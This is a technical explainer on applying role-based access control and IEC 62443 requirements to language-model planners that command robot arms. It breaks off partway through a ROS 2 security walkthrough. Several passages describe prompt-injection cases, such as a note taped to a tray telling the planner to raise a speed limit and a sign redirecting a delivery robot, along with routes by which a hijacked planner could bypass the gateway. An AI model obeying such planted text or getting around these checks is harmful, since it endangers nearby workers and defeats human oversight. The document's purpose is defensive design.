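# Role-based access control for AI agents that control physical hardware

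## AI agents that move machines, and how roles grant permissions

Role-based access control (RBAC) is a method for deciding who may do what in a computer system. An administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as bank teller or pharmacist, and assigns those roles to users, who can act only through them. The method comes from offices, banks and hospitals, where it mostly protects files and accounts. It can also control access to a robot arm if someone has worked out which commands count as permissions and which roles should hold them. That work matters more when the user is an AI model.

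Large language models increasingly serve as planners for robots. If a person asks for medicine to be taken from a table to a nurse, the model returns a sequence of steps, such as navigating, finding the object, grasping it and delivering it. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) treats such a model as an untrusted source of proposals because it takes in text from many places. A printed sign in front of the camera, a spoken sentence or a retrieved document can carry an instruction that the model follows as though its operator had given it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it can make the robot move. The planner may therefore suggest how to do a job, but something outside the planner has to decide whether the robot carries it out.

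### From a sentence to a motor

A fictional factory cell has one six-axis arm (an arm with six motorised joints), a tray, two fixtures, and a bench where people work within the arm's reach. A language-model agent is the planner. An operator types, "Load the pump housings from the tray into fixture 2."

The interface first identifies the person typing and can already check whether they have the right to give the arm any work. The planner then takes in the person's sentence, a camera image and the cell's status, and returns a short list of skills, the named, parameterised behaviours that the robot software offers, such as "pick housing 3" and "place it in fixture 2". The list is only text, so nothing has moved yet. It goes to the gateway, a component outside the planner that accepts or rejects each item. The gateway can compare the skill, the arm and the parameters with the requester's permissions.

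Once a skill is accepted, its code calculates where the gripper should close and what path the six joints should follow. Software can check that path against the allowed region and speed before the arm starts. The controller breaks the path into position targets, issuing a new one every few milliseconds, and uses sensor readings to correct the joints' positions. It can also keep speed, force and position within fixed limits while the arm moves. The drives then feed current to the motors, and a safety circuit can cut that current regardless of the software's commands.

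Chepuri and Srivastava describe a shorter, four-layer version of this path and identify failures that can occur along it. The person's instruction may be ambiguous. The planner may follow a planted instruction, the software that translates its plan may choose an action with more power than the job needs, and the controller may execute a valid command in an unsafe state. They conclude that a complete defence needs more than one filter.

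There is a further reason to spread the checks out, which is that information about the command thins as it travels. At the gateway the command still has a name, a requester and an object, but the gateway knows little about where a worker's hand is. At the drive there is only current, and nothing about it reveals who asked for it or why. Roles concern who and what, so the role check belongs at the gateway, and checks on position and force belong further down. (Some newer models output motion directly, without named skills, which takes away the most convenient place for a role check.)

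Four kinds of people deal with the cell, and the planner needs its own role. This is one reasonable way to divide the work, though plants differ.

| Role | Holder | Permissions in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Visiting staff | Read status, camera views and logs |
| Operator | Ines, Omar | Give the planner work; start and pause jobs |
| Setup technician | Ines | Teach new positions; move the arm manually at low speed; install skills |
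| Safety engineer | Bram | Change the arm's speed, force and workspace limits |
| Task agent | The planner | Read arm status; run "pick" and "place" on the arm |

Developers also use "role" for the part they give a language model in its prompt, for instance by telling it that it is a careful machine operator. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes this behavioural role from the agent's technical capabilities and its operational authority. A model told to act as a research analyst may still be able to construct an order and request its execution. The prompt usefully steers the model, but a role restricts what the model can do only when the access-control system records and enforces it.

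### The formal model and where it came from

Roles go back to the multi-user systems of the 1970s. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) gave the first formal model of them in *Role-Based Access Controls*, where they argued against the habit of applying a US defence standard to civilian organisations. That standard offered two kinds of control. Discretionary control lets users with access to a file pass that access on, while mandatory control uses secrecy labels to determine who may read what. Neither suits a hospital, where staff do not own the records they work with and the main concern is who may perform which acts. For example, a doctor can prescribe medicine but has no authority to pass that right to a nurse.

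Ferraiolo and Kuhn reduced the idea to three rules. A subject, meaning an active user, can execute a transaction only if it has an active role. The subject must be authorised for that role, and the role must be authorised for the transaction.

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, built a family of models on the same idea. Their base model has a set of users U, a set of roles R, a set of permissions P and a set of sessions S. Two relations connect them:

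- UA ⊆ U × R, the user assignment. If (u, r) is in UA, user u holds role r.
- PA ⊆ P × R, the permission assignment. If (p, r) is in PA, role r carries permission p.

Both are many-to-many. A user may hold several roles, and several roles may carry the same permission. Each session s belongs to a single user, user(s), for its whole life. It has a set of active roles, which must come from the roles that this user holds:

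roles(s) ⊆ { r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA }

The session's permissions are those of all its active roles together:

perms(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r ∈ roles(s) }

A request for permission p in session s can succeed only if p ∈ perms(s). The agent must therefore hold the right role and have it active in that session.

Suppose the cell's gateway opens a session s for the planner with roles(s) = {task agent}. The planner requests the skill "pick" on the arm, so p = (pick, arm). The request passes because PA contains the pair ((pick, arm), task agent) and the role is active. Then the camera captures a note taped to the tray with an instruction to raise the robot's speed limit, and the planner requests (set speed limit, arm). The only role with this permission is safety engineer, which is not in roles(s). The planner cannot activate that role because UA does not pair the planner with it, so the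 gateway refuses the request regardless of the note's content. Permissions in this model are always positive, so the gateway can refuse the request without a rule that forbids it.

Under Ferraiolo and Kuhn's third rule, a transaction can go ahead only if the role allows it, but they pointed out that the role's permission does not guarantee that it will. An organisation can add restrictions, as when a trainee holds the role of supervisor but may use only part of it. Any conditions a robot needs beyond roles, such as an approved task, a permitted region or a speed limit, are added in the same way. The role check can block some of the planner's commands, and later checks can block more.

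Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues brought the two lines of work together in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (2001). (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.) They defined a permission as approval to perform an operation on one or more protected objects, and specified the functions a conforming system must offer, including CheckAccess, which makes the decision in the worked example. According to NIST's project overview, *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, the model became an American national standard, INCITS 359, in February 2004 and was revised in 2012. By 2010, most users in organisations of 500 or more were using RBAC.

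Nearly all of those users were presumably people, and the model reflects that. Both the 1996 paper and the 2001 proposal define a user as a human being. Both mention autonomous agents as a possible extension (the 1996 paper names robots) but leave them out for simplicity. A planner can easily be added to U in the formal model, but some of the assumptions about human conduct do not apply to it. In the base model, for example, users choose which of their roles to activate. Sandhu (1998), in *Role-based Access Control*, concedes that this helps only if users exercise discipline about the roles they invoke. An untrusted planner should not be relied on for such discipline, so the gateway should fix the planner's active roles when the session opens and offer it no command for adding more.

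### Hierarchies and separation of duty

Roles can inherit permissions from one another. A role hierarchy is a partial order on R, where r₁ ≥ r₂ means that r₁ has every permission of r₂. In the cell, operator, setup technician and safety engineer all sit above observer, so they inherit the right to read logs and nobody has to list it for each role. But a permission added to observer also reaches every role above it immediately, even if nobody considered the consequences. Keeping the task agent outside the hierarchy prevents it from gaining permissions this way.

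Separation of duty divides a sensitive job so that no single user can complete it. The textbook example is a payment, which one person initiates and another authorises. In its static form, the constraint is a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is at least 2, and no user may hold n or more of the roles in rs. In the cell, ({setup technician, safety engineer}, 2) would prevent whoever teaches the arm a new motion from also raising the limits that contain it. A role hierarchy could undo this if the plant created a "cell manager" role above both, because its holder would inherit both sets of permissions. Sandhu left open whether a senior role may break an exclusion in this way. Ferraiolo and colleagues ruled this out by counting inherited roles as well as assigned ones.

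The dynamic form lets a user hold conflicting roles but not activate them together. In an example from Ferraiolo and colleagues, a cashier who is also a cashier supervisor must drop the cashier role, which means closing the cash drawer, before taking up the supervisor role. Ines, who is both an operator and a setup technician, would likewise have to end the production run before teaching the arm new positions. However, the formal definition counts only the roles active within one session, so Ines could open two sessions and activate one role in each. A cell that relies on dynamic separation should therefore also limit each user to one session at a time. Sandhu lists a cap on simultaneous sessions among the constraints a system can impose.

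Ferraiolo and Kuhn defined the dynamic form slightly differently. In their version, the same person may both initiate and authorise payments, but may not authorise a payment they initiated. The system therefore has to check the user's identity as well as the role. This rule often suits machine work better, because a small plant may have only two people qualified to write or approve jobs, and the system only needs to stop them from approving their own.

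All of these rules depend on correctly identifying who is acting. Sandhu warns that separation breaks down if one individual has two user identifiers. For people this is an administrative slip, but it is very easy to do with software, because one model can run under a dozen identifiers. If one copy of a planner proposes a job and another approves it, they formally satisfy the constraint, but the same planted sentence might sway both. An agent that uses Ines's login is worse still, since the gateway cannot distinguish it from Ines.

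### Lists, attributes and tokens

The oldest alternative to RBAC is the access-control list, which Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define as a list of the principals (the accountable users) with authority to access an object. This works for one arm, but if forty arms each have their own list, somebody has to find and remove Ines's name from all forty when she changes jobs. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) notes that users accumulate privileges over time when people are not removed. With RBAC, the administrator deletes only her old user-role pair from UA.

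Roles handle conditions poorly. Suppose operators may start a job only during their own shift and only with the gate closed. A role can't express these conditions, so the administrator must create a separate role for each combination, such as "morning operator, gate closed". Three shifts and two gate positions turn one role into six, and each further condition multiplies the number. Hu and colleagues call this "role explosion". Attribute-based access control avoids it by evaluating rules over attributes of the user, the object and the surroundings at the time of each request. RBAC is roughly the special case in which the role is the only attribute.

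Attribute-based rules make it harder to tell in advance what an agent may do. NIST describes the approach as easy to set up but complex to manage. With roles, an engineer can look at one row of the robot cell's table and know what the planner may request. Under attribute rules, that depends on values that change, and in a robot cell many of those values come from sensors that are sometimes wrong.

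Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket proving that whoever presents it may access the object it names. (The word does not refer here to what a robot can do.) *AgentCap* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. A policy engine runs seven checks on each proposed tool call and, if all of them pass, issues a signed, short-lived capability token. The token is valid only for a particular action, resource, purpose, agent and session, and for a limited number of calls. The agent presents it with the call, and a gateway verifies it before anything runs. An agent may delegate a token to another agent in the same session, but the action and resource stay the same, and the remaining calls, lifetime and delegation depth can only shrink.

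RBAC itself does not let users pass permissions on, so this difference is useful where a planner delegates parts of a job to helper agents. The methods also work well together. For the cell, it makes sense for the role to limit what the planner may ever request, and for conditions and tokens to narrow that limit for the current job.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

That outer bound should follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each user only the permissions that its present task needs. According to Ferraiolo and Kuhn, this means identifying the user's job, determining the smallest set of privileges needed to do it, and confining the user to that set. Loading housings requires "pick" and "place", but not the right to teach positions. RBAC makes least privilege possible but doesn't guarantee it. As Sandhu and colleagues say, a security officer can configure the system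 so that it violates the principle. If Bram gave the task agent every permission in P, the model would still allow it.

The level at which permissions apply matters just as much. Ferraiolo and Kuhn compare a bank teller, who enters deposits, with an accounting supervisor, who enters corrections. Both may need exactly the same read and write access to the same files, so only the transactions they run distinguish them. The problem is worse for a robot, because nearly every skill ends up as position targets for the same six joints. A permission to run "pick" is much narrower than a permission to write joint targets, which would also cover placing and swinging the arm across the bench at head height.

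The companion principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. An arm usually has more than one access point, perhaps a hand-held teaching unit, the manufacturer's programming port and a network interface. If the planner's computer can reach the controller directly over the network, its commands can bypass the gateway, and the role table won't restrict them.

How often the system checks a role also depends on what counts as one command. If a four-second pick counts as one command and the system sets a new target every four milliseconds, a single role check covers a thousand targets. The system relies on that result for the rest of the motion, though it may no longer be right if somebody withdraws the permission or walks up to the bench partway through.

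### Authorised is not the same as safe

An action is authorised if someone with the authority to allow it has done so, and safe if it will not cause harm. Chepuri and Srivastava define these properties separately, so an action can have one without the other. Authorisation depends on a mission M, a structured statement of the task that an operator has approved. Π_M(x, t) is the set of actions that the mission allows in state x at time t, and an action a is authorised when a ∈ Π_M(x, t). Safety is a function that takes a state and an action and returns 1 if the action is safe under the system's safety model and 0 otherwise.

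Their example is a delivery robot whose user has approved a trip to Room 101. A malicious sign says that the destination is now Room 103. The robot can get there without a collision and within its speed limit, so a monitor that checks only for physical danger would not stop it, and the package goes to the wrong room. In the cell, the arm might ruin the batch by placing every housing in fixture 1 instead of fixture 2, even if it moves slowly and gently.

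In the opposite case, which can injure people, the role check permits an action that has become unsafe. The planner requests a pick, Ines has approved the job, and the task agent role carries the permission. Then Omar reaches into the tray. The user, role and permission have not changed, so the role check would give the same answer if the gateway ran it again. The permission to open the gripper is likewise the same whether the gripper is over the fixture or somebody's foot. Roles also don't account for the order of operations. Sandhu and colleagues place control over sequences of operations outside RBAC's scope and suggest layering other controls on top.

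Chepuri and Srivastava therefore use two independent gates, and the robot acts only when both accept. Both gates still depend on human input. The safety gate uses an encoded model of danger, which may be incomplete, and an operator's valid signature on a mission does not prove that the mission was written correctly.

Refusing a command can also cause harm when the command controls a machine. When a database refuses a request, its data stay unchanged, so denial is a harmless default. But a robot arm may be holding a heavy casting over the bench or pressing on someone's wrist, and refusing the command that would lift the arm away makes things worse. Before filling in the role table, the cell's designers have to decide which commands must get through regardless of role, with stopping first among them. This decision is part of functional safety, the discipline of keeping control systems from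 hurting people.

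## What IEC 62443 requires, and what installed equipment can enforce

The usual starting point for protecting a factory's robots, presses and pumps is IEC 62443, a series of security standards for operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes. The International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop the series together and publish matching texts. The technical parts date from 2013 and 2018, so they were probably written without language-model planners in mind. They still cover a planner, because they count software processes and devices as users alongside people. How much this restricts the planner depends on the security level a plant chooses and on whether its machines can check permissions at all.

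### Zones, conduits and the planner's place

Four parts of the series matter for the example cell. The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *Automation and Control System Security Assurance* (2026), a guide for plant owners, explains how they fit together. Part 2-1 covers the policies and procedures of the asset owner, the organisation accountable for the control system. Part 3-2 covers risk assessment. Part 3-3 sets technical requirements for a whole control system, and part 4-2 sets them for single components such as a controller, a network switch or a software application. System requirements carry the prefix SR and component requirements the prefix CR, so SR 2.1 and CR 2.1 cover the same subject for a system and for a component.

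Both technical parts group their requirements under seven foundational requirements. Identification and authentication control establishes who is making a request, and use control determines what they may do. RBAC belongs to use control but depends on identification. The other five foundational requirements are system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events and resource availability.

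Under part 3-2, the owner divides the plant into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of assets with common security requirements, and a conduit is a group of communication channels that connects zones. The owner must separate business systems from control systems, and safety-related assets from the rest. The standard also recommends separate zones for wireless devices, temporarily connected devices, and devices connected through external networks.

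The planner could go in the same zone as the arm's controller, which would be convenient for whoever installs it. But it would then share a network with the controller, the drives and the programming port, and could try to reach any of them without passing the gateway. A zone of its own is the better choice. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the recommendation on external networks points the same way. The cell then has three zones:

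- The agent zone contains the planner's computer and the camera feed.
- The control zone contains the gateway, the arm's controller and the drives.
- The safety zone contains the safety circuit and the sensors that detect people.

The only conduit from the agent zone goes to the gateway. The agent zone has no conduit to the safety zone because the planner doesn't need to communicate with the safety circuit to do its job.

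### What a security level measures

The risk assessment gives each zone and conduit a target security level (SL) from 1 to 4, which describes the attacker it is meant to withstand. In the use-control chapter of ISA's *Security for industrial automation and control systems, Part 4-2* (2018), SL 1 covers casual or coincidental misuse. SL 2 covers someone who uses simple means and has few resources, generic skills and low motivation. SL 3 covers someone who uses sophisticated means and has moderate resources, moderate motivation and skills specific to industrial control systems. SL 4 covers someone with the same means and skills as in SL 3, but with extended resources and high motivation.

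The same four numbers are used for three kinds of security level. The target level, SL-T, is what the owner wants for a zone. The capability level, SL-C, is what a product can provide by itself when properly configured. The achieved level, SL-A, is what the running zone has. Each can differ between foundational requirements, so a controller might be strong on integrity and weak on use control.

Suppose the control zone has a target of 2 for use control. The gateway is new and has a capability of 3, but the arm's controller is fifteen years old, has no user accounts and does not reach even 1. The zone can still meet its target because IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013, part 3-3) does not require every component to support every requirement at the target level. Designers can count a compensating countermeasure towards the achieved level if they document it. In this case, the gateway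 makes the checks that the controller cannot. The zone keeps its achieved level only while no command can reach the controller by another route.

These definitions are hard to apply to an AI planner. Someone who redirects the planner by taping a note to a tray uses simple means and generic skills, which suggests SL 2. But the skills in the definitions can come from the hijacked planner instead of the attacker, and the planner may be far more capable with industrial protocols. An owner concerned about prompt injection therefore has a reason to choose SL 3 for the planner's conduit, even if sophisticated attackers are unlikely to target the plant.

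A planner that misreads an image and requests the wrong action, with no attacker involved, most closely matches the coincidental misuse covered by SL 1. The standard provides the least protection against software at this level.

### Authorisation enforcement, from SL 1 to SL 4

Requirement 2.1 in both technical parts, authorisation enforcement, has a base form and four enhancements. The base form applies from security level (SL) 1, enhancements 1 and 2 from SL 2, enhancement 3 from SL 3, and enhancement 4 only at SL 4.

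ISA illustrates the requirement with role-based control, which is in effect the CheckAccess decision of the NIST model. The guidance also lists identity-based and rule-based policies, so roles are not compulsory at this stage. It allows privileges to vary with the time of day, the user's location and the means of access, so a plant can set conditions that are hard to express as roles.

At system level, SR 2.1 in its base form requires the control system to be able to enforce the authorisations of "all human users", as The Art of Service's *IEC 62443 62443-3-3-FR2-SR-2-1* restates it. This does not cover a planner, which is a software process. The component version, CR 2.1, refers to "all identified and authenticated users", which seems broad enough to include software. But the planner must first be identified and authenticated, and the requirement to do this for software processes (SR 1.2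 and CR 1.2) begins at SL 2. At SL 1, a plant can therefore comply with both parts without identifying its planner or checking the planner's commands.

At SL 1, the base requirement would apply to an agent that logged in as Ines, but the agent would then have all her permissions, including the right to teach the arm new positions.

From SL 2, Enhancement 1 requires the component to enforce authorisation for all users, including humans, software processes and devices, based on "their assigned responsibilities and least privilege". This is the first level at which the planner needs its own permissions, so SL 1 is a poor choice for any zone that an AI agent can command.

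**Enhancement 2 (permissions mapped to roles)** also applies from SL 2. It requires that, for human users, an authorised role be able to define and modify which permissions belong to which roles. A note adds that this "should be applicable to software processes and devices as well", but "should" in a standard marks a recommendation, not a requirement. A supplier could therefore comply by giving people editable roles and software a fixed list of permissions. That would be a nuisance for the cell, because the task agent's permissions need to change whenever the job changes.

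This enhancement also exposes a gap in the cell's role table, because none of the five roles has permission to edit the table. The cell needs a sixth role, access administrator, that can change the other roles' permissions. Bram already controls the arm's speed and force limits, so under separation of duty, somebody else should hold the new role, perhaps someone from the plant's network staff. ISA warns against assuming that such a person sits at the top of a hierarchy, since a system administrator "should not necessarily encompass operator privileges". The cell's access administrator can allow operators to start jobs but can't start jobs personally.

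**Enhancement 3 (supervisor override)** applies from SL 3 and requires the component to support a manual override by a supervisor, for a configurable time or sequence of events. This is meant to let an operator react quickly to unusual conditions without logging out and back in as a more privileged user. ISA's explanation covers only human users. If an override raised the permissions of the planner's session for ten minutes, any planted instruction that arrived in that time could be carried out with the raised permissions. A careful designer would restrict overrides to human sessions, although the requirement doesn't include this restriction.

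Enhancement 4 covers dual approval. At SL 4, the component must support approval by two users where an action could seriously affect the industrial process, such as a change to a critical set point (the controller's target value). ISA advises against dual approval where safety depends on an immediate response, as in an emergency shutdown.

The owner of a plant at SL 2 or SL 3 is free to use dual approval, and may well want it for a few commands if the plant has an AI planner. But components certified to those levels may not support it.

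### The requirements for the cell at SL 2 and SL 3

With the planner in its own zone, the designers can look up what the standard requires at each security level. The table lists the requirements that affect the agent most directly and shows how they apply to the cell.

| Requirement | In the cell at SL 2 | Added at SL 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Software identity (1.2) | The planner authenticates to the gateway; copies may share an identity | Each copy has its own identity |
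| Credentials (1.5) | The planner's secret key has protection in storage and in transit | Hardware protects the key |
| Authorisation (2.1) | The gateway enforces the task agent's permissions; an administrator can edit roles | A supervisor can override for a set time or sequence of events |
| Remote sessions (2.6) | Local staff, or a timer, can end the planner's session | Nothing further |
| Simultaneous sessions (2.7) | No requirement | The gateway can cap the planner's sessions |
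| Audit records (2.8) | Each record has a time, a source and a result | Nothing further |

The row on remote sessions follows from the zoning. ISA treats a session as remote whenever it crosses a zone boundary, so moving the planner out of the control zone also brings its session under this requirement. An owner's risk assessment can limit the requirement to monitoring and maintenance sessions and exempt critical operations. The cell's designers shouldn't take that exemption for the planner. (Ending the session stops new commands, but it does not by itself stop an arm that is already moving.)

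SL 3 supports separation of duty in two ways. Requirement 2.7 caps simultaneous sessions, and unique identities help the gateway tell copies of one model apart, although they do not make those copies independent.

Meeting the requirement in the audit row may not be enough to trace a movement back to the planner. At every security level, an audit record must name its source, which may be a device, a software process or a human account. A separate requirement, non-repudiation (CR 2.12), covers whether the owner can prove that a given user took an action, even if the user denies it. On components with a human interface, it applies to human users from SL 1 upward, but it applies to software processes only at SL 4. After an accident at SL 3, the log may therefore name the task agent, but the component may not provide proof that the command came from that agent rather than from something using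 its identity.

According to the ISA Security Compliance Institute, access control must also not prevent essential functions, which maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of the equipment. They include safety functions, control of equipment that must stay available, and the operator's ability to see and manipulate the equipment. Stopping the arm and lifting it off somebody's wrist are clearly essential functions. The plant should keep the planner from becoming the only practical way to run the arm, because the planner's access would then start to count as essential and the gateway could no longer refuse it. Keeping a manual way to do the same work lets the gateway refuse the planner with little disruption.

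### Ready-made roles in the power industry

IEC 62443 requires roles but leaves each plant to define its own. Electricity companies have a standard list in IEC 62351, which MITRE ATT&CK's *Authorization Enforcement* (2020) cites for examples. That entry, part of a public catalogue of attack techniques and defences, recommends RBAC as a way to reduce the work of assigning permissions across the many devices in a control system.

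Part 8 of that standard predefines seven roles. A viewer can see what a device contains, and an operator can also perform control actions such as opening a circuit breaker. An engineer and an installer can configure the device, with somewhat different rights over its files and data. A security auditor reads audit logs, a security administrator manages security settings and decides who holds which role, and an RBAC manager changes the rights that roles carry. The security administrator and RBAC manager are counterparts of the access administrator that the robot cell lacked.

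Fixed role names help a utility that owns protective relays from several manufacturers, because "operator" should mean roughly the same on all of them. An engineer who knows the list of roles can predict what a new device will allow each role to do. In a robot cell, however, the integrator decides what "operator" means.

The predefined roles are too coarse for an AI agent. Viewer suits a model that only reads measurements and writes reports, but a model that must operate one breaker during one maintenance job would need operator, which carries control rights well beyond that job. No role in the list resembles that of the cell's task agent, which is limited to two skills on one arm. The standard permits additional roles, so a utility can define a narrower one, but that role lacks the shared meaning that makes the list useful. The list also has no counterpart to Bram's role, because it divides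 responsibility for data, configuration and security but doesn't assign responsibility for a machine's physical limits.

### The 2024 and 2026 revisions

A component that supports roles can't enforce them until somebody configures them, and part 2-1 covers that work. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2024), its second edition, sorts the owner's duties into eight groups, one of which is user access control. That group has separate requirements for least privilege, separation of duties, multiple approvals and the manual elevation of privileges. Two others apply specifically to software services, one covering their authentication and the other their right to log in interactively, as a person does at a screen. An agent that works by clicking through an operator's display needs that right, so an owner who wants such an agent will have to decide explicitly whether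 to grant it.

Part 2-1 grades an organisation's procedures by maturity level, while the technical parts grade a system by security level. At level 1, people carry out a procedure ad hoc. At level 2 the procedure is written down, at level 3 evidence shows that staff follow it consistently, and at level 4 the organisation can show improvement. A written rule that the administrator removes the planner's "place" permission at the end of each batch is level 2. Level 3 would require records showing that the administrator does so. CENELEC (2024), the European electrotechnical standards body, has adopted the edition and set 11 September 2027 as the latest date for withdrawing national standards that conflict with it.

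Part 4-2 is also under revision in Europe. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026) is a draft amendment that went out to national committees for comment, a stage called enquiry. It is meant to align the standard with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and it adds a full method for evaluating products, with acceptance criteria for each requirement. It does not change the levels at which the four enhancements of CR 2.1 apply.

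The 2018 guidance reserves changes to control components, including upgrades, for "qualified and authorized individuals". The draft drops the word "qualified" and reserves these changes for authorised users, expressly including software processes and devices. An AI agent that installs an update or modifies a configuration would then comply with the guidance, provided that it is authorised.

The draft's acceptance criteria, however, are narrower than its requirements. The draft keeps the broad base wording of CR 2.1, "all identified and authenticated users", but its pass criterion covers only human users. This resolves the ambiguity in the older text by leaving software out of the check. Enhancement 1 covers all users in its title and text, and the draft recommends that suppliers describe their authorisation mechanisms for software and devices, yet the pass criterion at SL 2 again mentions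 only human users. An evaluator who followed it literally could pass a product without testing what a software process can do.

That looks like a drafting slip, and committees can correct it during the enquiry. If it stayed in, it would weaken the one enhancement that an AI planner's restrictions mostly depend on. The draft also drops the note recommending that role mapping extend to software. A buyer who wants to connect an agent would be wise to ask the supplier for test results on software accounts, whatever the certificate covers.

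### What a certificate is evidence of

The requirements in IEC 62443 are collective engineering judgements. IEC says its technical decisions express, as nearly as possible, an international consensus of opinion. Part 3-3 aims to set common minimum requirements for each security level. It specifies what a system must be able to do, leaves the design to suppliers and integrators, and states that it does not contain enough detail to build a security architecture from.

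This consensus is useful because it draws on people from many companies who have seen control systems fail, and it gives buyers and suppliers a shared vocabulary. But the committee placed software authorisation at SL 2 and dual approval at SL 4 based on what seemed proportionate to the attacker at each level. The levels don't correspond to measured reductions in accidents or intrusions, so SL 3 isn't necessarily one and a half times as safe as SL 2.

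The ISA Security Compliance Institute cites a 2024 industry report which found that IEC 62443 was the most frequently used standard for OT compliance work. This shows that companies use the standard, but not whether its role checks prevent harm. To find that out, a researcher would have to compare incidents in plants with and without the checks, and allow for the likelihood that plants which seek certification are more careful in other ways too.

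IEC leaves certification to independent bodies. ISASecure's *Automation and Control System Security Assurance (ACSSA) Certification* describes a scheme, in effect since 17 February 2026, under which these bodies can assess a deployed control system together with its owner's procedures. Certificates last three years, with a yearly check. A planner's supplier might replace the underlying model many times in that period, which is a good argument for putting enforcement in the gateway, where the certified behaviour stays the same when the model changes.

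### Equipment that cannot check

Dividing a plant into zones limits how far a successful attack can spread. The planner in the example has no route to the press line next door. This partly supports the argument that an AI agent in a well-divided plant poses little risk because its zone's only exit leads to a gateway and any failure stays within one cell.

However, a useful planner needs a conduit that carries commands, and that conduit can also carry harmful ones. A simple firewall on the conduit filters traffic by address, port and protocol. "Pick" and "set speed limit" may travel between the same two computers over the same port, and the firewall then passes both. A role check is therefore needed to control what the planner can do to the machines that zoning lets it reach.

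Much then depends on the machine at the far end, and many of them have no means of asking who sent a command. In classic Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that is still common in factories, a write request contains a device number, an operation, an address and a value. It has no field for the sender's identity. A controller that uses it will normally carry out any well-formed write from any computer that can reach it. In the terms of the formal model there is no user and no session, so there are no active roles to look up. (A later, secured version of Modbus adds certificates, but an old controller cannot use them without new software, if anyone still writes software for it.)

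Shared passwords cause a similar problem on equipment that has accounts. Suppose three shifts and a maintenance contractor all log in to the controller as "operator" with one password. The controller can enforce that account's permissions, but it cannot identify who is using the account. An installer in a hurry may give the planner the same password, and the controller will then treat the planner as an authenticated operator. This may comply at SL 1, because the standard does not require unique identities for human users until SL 2. To revoke the planner's access later, the plant has to change the password for everyone.

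Such equipment will remain in use for a long time. IEC recognises in part 2-1 that a control system can last more than twenty years and that many older systems contain unsupported hardware and software. The security programmes for most of these older systems therefore address only a subset of the requirements.

New products also have gaps, though narrower ones. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, a supplier's own assessment of its supervisory control software, credits the product with the base requirement of CR 2.1 and enhancements 1 and 2, but marks supervisor override and dual approval "Fail". The product therefore meets SL 2 but not SL 3 on this requirement. *Fulfillment of the requirements (FR2)*, from the industrial drive maker SEW-Eurodrive, covers a product at SL 1 and recommends compensating measures at system level even for the base requirement. Two suppliers are too few to support an estimate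 of the market, but they suggest that an owner should read such tables before assuming that a modern component will check an agent's role.

Physical security is a traditional way to protect equipment that cannot check its users. Keeping the controller in a locked cabinet and giving keys only to trained staff partly substitutes for a login. CSF Tools' *AC-3*, a reproduction of NIST's guidance on access enforcement, accepts physical access control as a substitute for logical control in OT, but cautions that it may be too coarse when users need different functions. It is even weaker against a planner, which is already on the network and can reach the controller without opening the cabinet.

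The remaining option is to put the check in front of the machine. The cell's gateway can protect the old controller if the designers arrange three things:

- The network lets the controller accept connections only from the gateway.
- The gateway keeps the controller's password, if there is one, and the planner never sees it.
- Staff close every other route, including the programming port and any maintenance modem, or open it only under supervision.

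A request then passes through two separate connections. The planner authenticates to the gateway under its own identity, and the gateway checks the task agent's permissions. If they cover the request, the gateway opens its own connection to the controller and sends the command. The controller receives every command from a single user with full privileges, the gateway, so only the gateway's log can link a movement to the planner. Anyone who takes over the gateway can do anything the controller can, so the gateway should have a higher security level than the equipment it protects.

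This arrangement has another limit that better network security would not remove. An old controller may offer only one operation, "write this value to this address". Before the gateway can permit "pick" and refuse "set speed limit", somebody has to work out which addresses and values correspond to each command.

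## Writing permissions for a robot's commands

An engineer has to work out which register values mean "pick" because a single robot movement takes several forms on its way to the motors. It starts as a skill, travels as messages on a channel, may become a number in a controller register, and ends as a series of joint commands. A permission pairs an operation with an object, and the engineer can write permissions for any of these forms.

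| Level | Example of a permission | What the check can tell apart | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Run "pick" on the arm | Picking from placing | How the skill's code moves the arm |
| Message channel | Publish on the arm's velocity channel | One program or channel from another | The values in the messages |
| Controller register | Write to register 20 | One setting from another | What the number means to the controller |
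| Joint command | Set a target for joint 3 | One joint from another | The task that the motion serves |

Permissions for skills are the easiest to review, since Ines can read "pick, arm" and judge whether the planner needs it. But such a permission allows everything the skill's code allows. If "pick" accepts any coordinates, a planner with permission to run it can also reach across the bench, and permission to run a skill called "run script" would allow nearly everything the controller can do.

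Permissions based on register values are more precise but break more easily. Suppose that writing 3 to register 20 starts the job "load fixture 2". The gateway can permit the value 3 and refuse 4, but this rule will be wrong if somebody renumbers the jobs. Some controllers also pack several on/off commands into the bits of one register, so permission to start a job may include permission to reset a fault.

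All motion passes through the joint level, so a check there is hard to bypass. The check can easily compare a joint angle with a limit, but it cannot determine which skill a motion belongs to. For the example cell, the planner should have permissions for skills, and only the gateway should have permissions for the levels below.

### Access control in ROS 2, step by step

Many robots pass messages between their programs using ROS 2, the second generation of the open-source Robot Operating System. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) explains that ROS 2 programs consist of nodes, which communicate in three ways. A topic is a channel to which nodes publish messages and other nodes subscribe. A service answers a single request. An action handles a longer task, reports progress and can be cancelled, so it suits a skill such as "pick".

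By default, ROS 2 sends these messages through middleware that follows the Data Distribution Service (DDS) standard. A set of tools called SROS2 configures the security extensions to DDS. *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019) explains how ROS 2 uses these extensions.

1. An engineer creates a keystore with two certificate authorities, one that signs identities and one that signs permissions. In the default layout both use the same certificate, so whoever holds its private key can create a new identity and also decide what that identity may do. A plant that wants separation of duty should use two.
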